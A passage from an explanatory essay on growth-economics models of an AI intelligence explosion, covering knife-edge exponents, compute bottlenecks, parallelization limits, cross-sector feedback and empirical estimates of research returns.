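For AI, the loop depends on L = CA, which gives the number of researchers but not how good they are. If A rises a thousandfold, the same computers run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says the model isn't really one of an *intelligence* explosion.

He still thinks it is useful as a lower bound. An AI workforce could also try to make its successors more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine better AI with more of it. An AI with both options should do at least as well as one that can only become cheaper to run. But the lower bound holds only if AI can already do all the research, as the equation assumes.

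Without that assumption, Tadepalli argues, Jones's equation has an implausible consequence. L is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that all contribute to the result. In this model, efficiency is how much work AI gets from each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all.

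People have to do the tasks that AI cannot do, and these tasks limit the whole project however many AI researchers there are. The limit depends on how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At Tadepalli's central value for this, an AI that can do half of the tasks raises research capacity to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could achieve alone. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times. If no task can make up for another, the limits are 2 and 10 times. When AI's share of the tasks stops rising, research capacity levels off and p falls back towards 1 − β, so efficiency alone cannot sustain an explosion.

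Improving capability alone can't cause an explosion either, because a fixed amount of AI labour would have to spread over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If efficiency is proportional to A, the condition on efficiency is again λ > β.

Greater intelligence can enter the equation only through a further assumption. Existing estimates of r for AI are based on training efficiency, which lets a developer train a more capable model on the same computers but doesn't directly supply more copies. Chan and colleagues get back to L = CA by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in training efficiency, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption.

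Its importance is easy to calculate. Suppose that effective labour rises as A^η, so that their assumption is η = 1. The exponent becomes

p = 1 + λη − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth blows up only if η is above 0.83. If η is 0.8, p is 0.98 and growth is slower than exponential. If η is 1.5, p is 1.4. Chan and colleagues suggest that η could exceed 1, because even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. η could also be lower, or fall as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that if capability has a hard ceiling, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capability does not, so the AI would become ever cheaper to train without becoming a better researcher.

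## Why steady exponential growth needs an exact balance

Under the power law dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1. Any smaller p gives slower growth, and any larger p makes A blow up in finite time. Economists therefore call exponential growth a knife-edge case. Unless something ties p to 1, a self-improving AI seems very unlikely to grow exponentially.

### The knife edge in growth economics

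Solow's *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994) traces this problem to the models of Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar in the 1940s, decades before anyone applied it to AI. In those models capital grows at one fixed rate and effective labour (the workforce adjusted for rising productivity) at another. If capital grows by 4% a year and effective labour by 3%, the economy runs out of workers. If the rates are reversed, unemployment keeps rising. Nothing in the models makes the two rates equal. Steady growth in later models still requires equal rates, but the ratio of output to capital can adjust, which moves the economy towards that balance. When labour gets scarce, firms use more machines per worker, each extra machine adds less output, and capital growth slows until it matches the growth of effective labour.

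The need for an exact balance returned in the 1980s with models in which growth could continue without outside technical progress. They assumed that doubling capital, which could include skills and knowledge, exactly doubles output. Robert Lucas had noticed that slightly diminishing returns would end permanent growth in such a model, and Solow worked out what slightly increasing returns would do. If output is K^1.05, where K is capital, a 20% rise in capital raises output by just over 21%. The difference from a proportional rise might be undetectable. Yet if the economy invests a tenth of its output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. For this to take a million years, the exponent would have to be about 1.00001. Solow thought it was unrealistic to expect exactly constant returns.

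Charles Jones criticized Paul Romer's model of research for making the same assumption. In Romer's model ideas don't get harder to find (β is zero), so a fixed number of researchers gives p = 1. Jones's model relies on population growth instead, but steady population growth also needs an exact balance, because the number of people added each year has to be proportional to the number already alive. The requirement comes from assuming exponential growth, and Growiec (2010) reports that later work extended the criticism to every model that can produce such growth.

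Growiec also finds, in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, that other precise shapes, such as the logistic curve, need at least one exact condition. This is only a limited defense of assuming exponential growth, because moving p slightly away from 1 changes A's long-run behavior, whereas A can still level off under a slightly altered logistic equation, even if its path is no longer exactly logistic.

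He also claims that an infinitesimal change to some parameter can overturn the long-run prediction of any of these models. This is a stronger objection to the knife-edge argument. For example, the rule dA/dt = 0.1√A from the table of outcomes gives slow but unbounded growth. Adding a billionth of A² to the right-hand side speeds up progress by one part in a hundred million at A = 1. A then follows the slow curve closely for thousands of years, but becomes infinite after about 11,200 years. A prediction of slow growth for ever therefore also depends on some terms being exactly zero.

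### Yudkowsky's keyhole

In 2008 Yudkowsky made a version of the knife-edge argument about AI. He wrote that once an AI's improvements feed back into the AI itself, progress should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

Yudkowsky attributed this to folding "a whole chain of differential equations" in on itself. *Why AI may not foom* objects that his preceding paragraph contains only one such equation, dy/dt = my, which describes an investor who reinvests the interest on bonds. This equation gives steady exponential growth whatever the value of m, so the example has exactly the balance that Yudkowsky considers improbable. The balance holds because a second bond pays as much interest as the first. Returns to research are not guaranteed to stay constant in this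 way, because finding the same algorithm twice is worth no more than finding it once.

The keyhole also combines two separate conditions, an exponent of 1 and a speed that people can keep up with. When a reader pressed Yudkowsky, he described the keyhole as the human timescale and said that an AI would probably be much slower or much faster. But p = 1 doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff, because exponential growth can have a doubling time of a second or a thousand years. Takeoff can also be gradual when p isn't 1. The same reader replied that people do the early work on an AI, so its progress starts at human speed. How long it stays at that speed depends on how far p is from 1.

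### How wide the edge is

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table compares later doublings with the first.

| p | Doubling time after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings | Time to blow-up, in first doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.0 times the first | 4.0 times | none |
| 0.99 | 1.07 times | 1.15 times | none |
| 1.01 | 0.93 times | 0.87 times | 145 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 times | 0.25 times | 15 |
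| 1.5 | 0.03 times | 0.001 times | 3.4 |

With p = 1.01, the doubling time falls by only 7% while A rises a thousandfold. It halves only after a hundred doublings, when A would have risen by a factor of 10³⁰, and growth would almost certainly have hit a ceiling before then. With p = 1.1, the doubling time halves after ten doublings, a change that an observer with good data would notice.

For the doubling time to change by no more than a factor of two over n doublings, p must be within 1/n of 1. That means between 0.9 and 1.1 for ten doublings, and between 0.99 and 1.01 for a hundred. Growth that stays steady forever requires p to be exactly 1, but a forecast for the next decade or two requires only a rough balance. Even a rough balance can't be taken for granted. If p were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, it would have a one-in-five chance of being between 0.9 and 1.1.

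### Steady growth from growing inputs

Growth can also stay steady with p well below 1 if something outside the loop keeps growing. In Jones's equation, if research labour L grows at a constant rate, A settles into growth of

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Growth is self-correcting, as in the later models of capital and labour. If A grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can offset, and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, the growing workforce more than offsets the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up. This holds for any positive β. With λ = 0.6 and a workforce growing by 10% a year, A grows by 12% a year if β is 0.5 and by 6% if β is 1. With a fixed workforce, p would be 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second, and growth would be far slower than exponential in both.

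Yudkowsky had asked his critics for a plausible negative feedback other than diminishing returns. Here diminishing returns are enough, because growing inputs offset them.

Growth can remain steady even after machines take over the research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) let the number of research machines grow with technology as well as with population. Technology growth then rises from λ/β times population growth to λ/(β − λ) times, as long as λ is below β. They take λ/β to be about a third, from Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the wider economy, so automating research raises technology growth from a third of population growth to half of it. The effect is much larger when λ is close to β. Technology growth would rise from 0.8 to 4 times population growth if λ/β were 0.8, and from 0.95 to 19 times if it were 0.95.

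If λ equals β, the closed loop has p = 1, but growth still accelerates when inputs grow. A developer that kept adding computers to this balanced loop would see its growth rate rise every year.

### What decades of exponential progress show

AI developers have had rapidly growing inputs. According to Trammell and Korinek, the number of virtual researchers that the world's stock of Nvidia chips could support has doubled about every ten months for six years, a roughly 150-fold increase. This count is hypothetical because it assumes software as efficient as the human brain, but the growth in chips is real. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power.

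A steady exponential trend under these conditions doesn't show that p = 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency has doubled every year for two decades while people did the research, and that β is 0.5. AI then takes over all the research, initially with the same total effort, and developers stop adding people and computers. The last three columns give efficiency as a multiple of its level when AI took over.

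| λ | Earlier yearly growth in research effort | p afterwards | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 138% | 0.9 | 1.95 | 19.6 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | 2.00 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 1.1 | 2.05 | 70 | 135,000 |

All three rows have the same history of efficiency, but we can distinguish them by the growth of research effort, because it determines λ/β.

Even together, the two records leave p uncertain. Trammell and Korinek point out that Bloom and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β but can't tell whether λ and β are both very low or both very high. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.05, past effort and efficiency would have grown exactly as in the third row. But p would be 1.01, and efficiency would rise about 1,300-fold in ten years instead of 135,000-fold.

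In the extreme case where λ and β are both zero, more researchers add nothing, and a fixed number can sustain constant growth. Some economists favour models close to this. So steady growth with rising budgets counts against p = 1 only if the extra effort was useful.

Outside inputs can't grow exponentially forever. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), who defend models like Romer's as more general than they appear, observe that population is the only input that could plausibly keep growing without being produced. Chips, by contrast, have to be manufactured, which costs money. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at under 2% of American output. If that spending doubled every ten months, it would equal all American output within about five years. Better chips would allow computing power to grow for longer, but their improvement may itself depend on AI research, in which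 case it is part of the self-improvement loop.

### A minimum generation time and a drifting exponent

A minimum generation time can also turn accelerating growth into steady growth, as in the earlier example with a one-month floor. Generations then don't have to shorten at an exact rate, but the percentage gain per generation still has to stay constant. Here too, growth stays close to steady for a while if the gain is only roughly constant. If each gain were 1% smaller than the last, starting from 50%, the twentieth would still be 41%.

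The exponent can also change over time and pass through 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect this elasticity of progress with respect to capability to change, for example because a shortage of human labour or data begins to slow research. If it falls evenly from 1.1 to 0.9 over twenty doublings of A, a doubling time that starts at one year shortens to 8.5 months after ten doublings and then lengthens to a year again. Growth stays close to exponential over a millionfold rise in capability, although the exponent equals 1 only for an instant. Over the same twenty doublings, a constant exponent of 1.1 would have reduced the doubling time to three months, and a constant 0.9 would have increased it to four years.

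Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on the direction of the drift. If the elasticity rises from 0.9 to 1.1 instead, the doubling time lengthens to 17 months and then returns to a year. Growth over the whole period again looks roughly steady, but it is about to accelerate. Growth looks steady only if the drift is also slow compared with the growth in A. If the elasticity fell from 1.5 to 0.5 over the same twenty doublings, the growth rate would rise almost sixfold before coming back down.

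### The assumption of a power law

The knife-edge argument assumes that p could have taken any value, so it almost certainly isn't 1. Ord objects that this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of a power law. He is defending A log A, which seems even less likely than exponential growth if we consider only powers of A. If we are unsure what form progress takes, we might give that function a nonzero probability, and a process with the right mechanism would follow it without any luck. The same reply applies to exponential growth.

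Copying is one such mechanism. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can do all the work, including building more machines. If technology stays the same, twice as many machines build twice as many new ones, so the stock grows exponentially for the same reason the investor's bonds do. This is a reason to put real weight on p = 1, as Solow asked for, but not a strong reason to expect it in practice. If land and other natural resources account for 5% of income and their supply is fixed, the exponent falls to 0.95. If the machines also improve, growth accelerates. Self-improvement means building better machines, so the argument from copying covers the part of AI growth least relevant here.

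A limit on the growth rate is more relevant to research. Trammell and Korinek consider the possibility that some experiments have to follow one another, so that adding researchers can raise the growth rate only up to a maximum. For example, suppose that

dA/dt = 0.7A × A/(A + 9)

At A = 1 the growth rate is 7% a year and the elasticity is 1.9. A power law with those values would blow up within 16 years. Here, however, the growth rate rises to 64% when A is 91 and never exceeds 70%. The elasticity falls toward 1 but stays above it, so growth accelerates and then becomes exponential. Replacing the 9 with another positive number changes when this happens but not the final growth rate.

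However, the maximum has to stay constant. Trammell and Korinek note that better technology might let researchers run more of their work in parallel, which would raise the maximum as A rises. If it rose as any fixed power of A, however small, growth would still blow up. They say we can only speculate today about how the maximum depends on A.

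## Fixed compute, parallel work and several feedback loops

Better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The earlier example in which efficiency became infinite after about 15 years left out these tests. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips eventually limits the pace of research, and the exponent p falls as capability rises.

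In the extreme case, every idea needs the same amount of testing. Once there are enough AI researchers to keep all the experimental chips busy, more of them add nothing. Research effort then stays constant, and Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β)

Under this rule A^β rises by the same amount every year, so A grows like t^(1/β), with no ceiling. If β is 0.5 and A starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 70% a year, it takes 26 years to reach 100 and 283 years to reach 10,000.

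### How easily thinking replaces experiments

A laboratory can often make up for running fewer experiments by designing them more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 21% more computing power per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5.

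Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine experimental compute and cognitive labour into a single measure of research effort. They ask when growth explodes if AI can do all the labour and compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research, so λ times that weight must exceed β. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as A rises. They find a negative β implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion.

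The table shows how p changes as A rises. It uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, gives the two inputs equal weight at the start, and again begins at 70% a year.

| σ | p at A = 1 | p at A = 10 | p at A = 100 | Time to A = 100 | Time to A = 10,000 | Eventual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 18 years | 188 years | slow, like t² |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 11 years | 38 years | slow, like t⁵ |
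| 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 8 years | 16 years | blow-up after 29 years |

All three rows start with the same exponent. In the last row p passes 1 only when A reaches 25, so a laboratory that measured its feedback loop at the start would wrongly conclude that growth was bound to slow down.

When σ is just below 1, adding AI researchers can still raise research effort a lot before the shortage of chips stops any further increase. In this example, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort with σ = 0.5, but they could raise it 16-fold with σ = 0.8 and about 500-fold with σ = 0.9.

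### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each laboratory's research compute per employee with the cost of employees relative to compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period. If laboratories responded by using much more of it per person, σ is high.

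This calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace compute. But experiments also have to get bigger as the leading models do, since an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In an alternative calculation, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

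The estimates differ because raw compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they wanted raw compute, they were shifting toward an input that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could easily replace labor. If they wanted frontier experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, as they would if labor couldn't replace it.

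The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Only changes in the ratio affect the estimates of σ, so a constant ratio of nine to one would leave both unchanged, but nobody has shown that the ratio was constant.

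Whitfill and Wu reran both calculations in several ways, such as leaving out 2024, when AI may have been helping with research, or using only DeepMind, whose wage data were the best. The estimate for frontier experiments always stayed near or below zero. The estimate for raw compute was mostly between 1.5 and 2.8 but fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the drop to 0.89 crosses the threshold at 1.

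Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They argue that researchers only need to measure how much faster algorithms improve when AI gets more capable, not the full relationship between compute, people and AI. This would avoid having to choose between raw compute and frontier experiments, but laboratories would have to repeat the measurement as capability rose.

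AI might also get more out of each experiment. Whitfill and Wu's frontier calculation includes a factor for how well researchers extrapolate from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many as it could at full scale. Whitfill and Wu keep this factor constant, but a more capable AI might learn from ever smaller tests. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 as before, growth would still blow up at low σ if the number of useful experiments rose more than 1.78-fold with each doubling of A. Efficient algorithms alone don't achieve this, because they increase the effective size of experiments and of the frontier model equally.

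### Research that has to happen in order

Even with unlimited chips, researchers could not run every useful experiment at once, because some work has to wait for the results of other work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) develops this idea, which Trammell and Korinek had raised earlier. Jones's exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, but it sets no limit on the speed of research. With λ = 0.6, a laboratory could make progress a thousand times faster by hiring 100,000 times as many researchers.

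Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. AI research has the same problem, because some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs but don't shorten any of them. A laboratory also can't skip the sequence by trying every possible model. If a model had 10 trillion parameters and each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

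Researchers also have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they pursue different ideas, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing up and recombining work "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, the effective research input is the smaller of the available research effort and the amount this technology can put to use.

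If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, growth explodes later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell doesn't estimate how fast it improves, but the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, in which each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, shows how much the rate matters. The table assumes that the limit on parallel work applies from the start and that the first doubling takes a year.

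| Rise in the usable workforce with each doubling of A | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 1.10 | 93% | blow-up after 15 years |
| 1.9-fold | 1.06 | 96% | blow-up after 26 years |
| 1.78-fold | 1 | 100% | exponential growth |
| 1.5-fold | 0.85 | 111% | slow but unbounded growth |

Being able to use 1.9 times as many researchers instead of twice as many delays the blow-up by 11 years.

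The limit might not apply at first, though. AI researchers can all start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Suppose the jump leaves room for a thousand times the initial workforce. Even in the bottom row, filling that room would take 12 years and 24 doublings of efficiency, a rise of about 17-million-fold. Growth would slow down afterwards, so the limit would prevent a singularity in the mathematical sense but not the kind of explosion Good described.

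If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, the closed loop won't explode in Trammell's model either. But if they have improved faster, an explosion no longer follows, because past research may never have come close to the limit. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers was usually the more important constraint.

The model covers only the gain from having more researchers. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent and might develop better judgement about which experiments to run. AI researchers would presumably not leave to found rival companies. Developers might make their thinking more diverse than that of human researchers, although copies of a model currently share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

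He proposes measuring the limit by giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then see whether better coordination tools raise that size. They would have to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of running out of easy improvements, since a large group runs out sooner.

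### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving some algorithms and poor at improving others. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiencies of the two processes, and suppose that AI helps to improve only A₂. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose training takes 100 units of compute, 99 for the process that AI can improve and 1 for another process. If nobody improves the other process, the total cannot fall below 1 unit, so overall efficiency can rise at most a hundredfold.

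The acceleration ends long before that. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 for the process that AI improves, overall efficiency grows faster and faster only while that process accounts for more than about 94% of the total cost. Its share falls to that level when the total cost has dropped to 16 units and efficiency is only 6.25 times its starting level. After that, each further improvement saves a smaller part of the total and so adds less to the next round of research.

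Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Early on, it would be hard to distinguish from the start of an explosion. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its own limit. For instance, if the low-level programs that run a model on its chips are already 50% efficient, their efficiency can at most double.

They expect AI to help most where it takes few resources to check whether a change works, such as in making trained models run faster. It may help less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. They therefore recommend recording which types of algorithm AI is speeding up. If AI later also began to improve the other process, growth could spurt again or keep accelerating.

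### Fields that speed each other up

The extra inputs considered so far only weaken the feedback loop, but connections with other fields can strengthen it. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let a laboratory run more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors linked in this way and derive a condition for explosive growth.

The condition uses a feedback matrix, a table of elasticities. Each entry is the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when technology in that sector or another rises by 1%. This invented example has two sectors.

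| A 1% rise in | speeds up software progress by | speeds up chip progress by |
|---|---|---|
| software | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| chips | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. But suppose software improves by 4% and chips by 3%. Software progress then speeds up by 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.1%, and chip progress by 0.4 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.1%. In both sectors, progress rises by a larger percentage than the technology, so both growth rates increase.

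For tables like this one, there is always a mix of improvements that speeds up progress in every sector by the same multiple of that sector's own improvement. This multiple is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it exceeds 1. Here it is about 1.03. With a single sector, it is p. Burtsev's reproduction number for a network of laboratories is the same kind of quantity, with laboratories in place of sectors.

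There is an easier test for two sectors that each fall short of 1. Growth is explosive if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Here the effects are 0.4 and 0.3, which give 0.12, and the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, which give 0.10, so growth is explosive. If software's effect on chip research were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the product of the effects would be 0.09 and growth would eventually slow down.

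### Revenue that buys more compute

A better AI also earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips. Investment then becomes part of the feedback loop, and compute is no longer a fixed outside input. Hoffman's AI, which traded for its hardware, benefited from this kind of loop.

Cunningham and colleagues add up three effects, and growth accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so the loop through algorithms alone has a strength of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Suppose also that capability rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency and each 1% increase in capability raises revenue by 0.5%.

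- The loop through algorithms contributes 0.8.
- Revenue pays for training compute and data. If 1% more of both raises capability by 0.3%, this contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
- Revenue also pays for chips to run experiments and AI researchers. If 1% more of these speeds up algorithm research by 0.2%, this contributes 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.2. The division by 0.5, which is β, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

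The total is 1.15, so a loop that would slow down with fixed compute accelerates once revenue buys more.

Investment matters most if thinking can't replace experiments. Suppose AI researchers are plentiful and only chips limit research. The developer spends a constant fraction of its revenue on chips, whose price stays the same. We can apply the two-sector test to algorithms and chips, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. The strength of algorithms' feedback on their own growth falls short of 1 by 0.5. For chips the shortfall is 1, because owning more of them doesn't by itself speed up purchases. The product of the two shortfalls is 0.5. Chips speed up algorithm research with an elasticity of 0.6, so growth is explosive if revenue rises by more than 0.83% (0.5/0.6) for every 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

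Revenue might not rise that quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that customers pay for. An AI could become very good at optimising code, where results are easy to check, while a lack of data limits its usefulness in other work. Algorithmic progress might then accelerate for a while with little effect on the developer's income.

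The economic loop can operate within one company or across a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is plainly happening already. The larger economic loops are slower than the loop through algorithms because manufacturers must build more factories. The matrix test ignores these delays, so it shows whether growth eventually accelerates but not whether this takes months or decades.

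### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, a singularity occurs within six years when AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors.

The simulation takes this level of automation as given, so the six years show what could follow if AI can do the research, not when it will be able to. The two-sector test shows why even the 5% could matter. If software research on its own reaches an elasticity of 0.98 and the other sector reaches 0.5, the product of their shortfalls from 1 is only 0.01, and cross-effects slightly above 0.1 in each direction are enough for an explosion. If software reaches only 0.6, the cross-effects have to be about 0.45. Modest automation elsewhere can therefore cause an explosion only if software research is already close to the threshold.

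Their result also depends on how quickly AI takes over further tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn it if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model, which covers AI research alone, gives an idea of how fast that is. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and his central value for how easily one research task can make up for another, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink by more than 20% with each doubling of A, for example from 50% to below 40%. If no task can make up for another, the share has to shrink by more than 44% per doubling.

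Automation can remove a bottleneck in human labour, but not the need for experimental compute, which Tadepalli leaves out of his model. If experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests, fully automated software research could still be limited by the supply of chips, and the date of any singularity would depend on how fast investment could increase that supply.

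## What the measurements say about the exponent

No AI yet does all of its developers' research, so nobody has measured the closed loop directly. Researchers instead estimate the returns to research, r, from periods when people did the work. The simplest way is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. To do this, they must first decide what counts as efficiency and whose effort produced it.

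### The American economy as a test case

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r by several methods. They started with Bloom and colleagues' data for the United States, where total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, compared with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 0.32. When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation with random fluctuations added, they got 0.25. The standard error was 0.06, assuming that more research speeds up progress.

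The three figures are close, but they don't determine the exponent p, which also depends on the size of λ and β. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. The best fit has λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1 and found a β of 3.1. If research effort rose in proportion to productivity, p would be −3.1 with the first pair of values and −1.1 with the second.

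The data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research had no effect. Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 artificial data sets to see how far chance could move the estimates, and λ came out negative in six. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, affected productivity. Accepting the estimate of r therefore requires assuming that it did.

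The estimate of r also depends on what counts as an input. For computer chess, the input could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster, which makes r look lower. Leaving out an input makes r look higher. If growing computing power for experiments drove part of the progress, counting only researchers attributes that part to them.

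Dividing growth rates can also mislead when λ and β are small, because growth then takes a long time to settle. In the earlier example, research effort grows by 78% a year and efficiency eventually doubles every year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, any gap between the current and eventual growth rates halves in about two years. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r is the same, but the gap takes 20 years to halve. Data on modern AI cover only a little over a decade, so the ratio might still reflect conditions at the start.

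### Estimates for software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates for fields closer to AI. Every row of this table except the last comes from Erdil and colleagues.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
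| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. To measure effort, Erdil and colleagues counted the people who wrote papers on both computer vision and deep learning. The estimated exponent ranged from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, which is consistent with both a fizzle and an explosion. That range doesn't account for the possibility that counting authors was the wrong way to measure effort.

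The estimate in the last row is much rougher. In a survey of many types of algorithms, the median one improved by 28% a year on large problems. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of 4. Eth and Davidson say readers should be especially skeptical of this estimate. Programming jobs are a poor measure of algorithm research, because most programmers never try to invent a faster algorithm.

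Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates for language models, vision and reinforcement learning in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges fall on both sides of it, and Ho and Whitfill describe the data on inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

### Adjusting the estimates for a closed loop

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures to represent AI research with fixed hardware. They raise r by up to a factor of two because improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, multiply the gains from better training. They support this with an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same as progress in training algorithms. They allow up to another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. Their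 best guess after these adjustments is that r is about 1 to 4.

Next they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all the research, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes to prevent it. They hesitated to publish a number in case readers gave it too much weight.

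These three adjustments are judgements, and they affect r more than the data do. The two upward ones could together multiply r by four, and the downward one halves it. The adjustment for work after training is also incomplete. It adds progress to the numerator, but the relevant effort in the denominator also grew faster if laboratories moved people into that work faster than they expanded overall.

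Davidson and Houlden's simulations used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and also included a limit on software progress. They thought a software explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into one.

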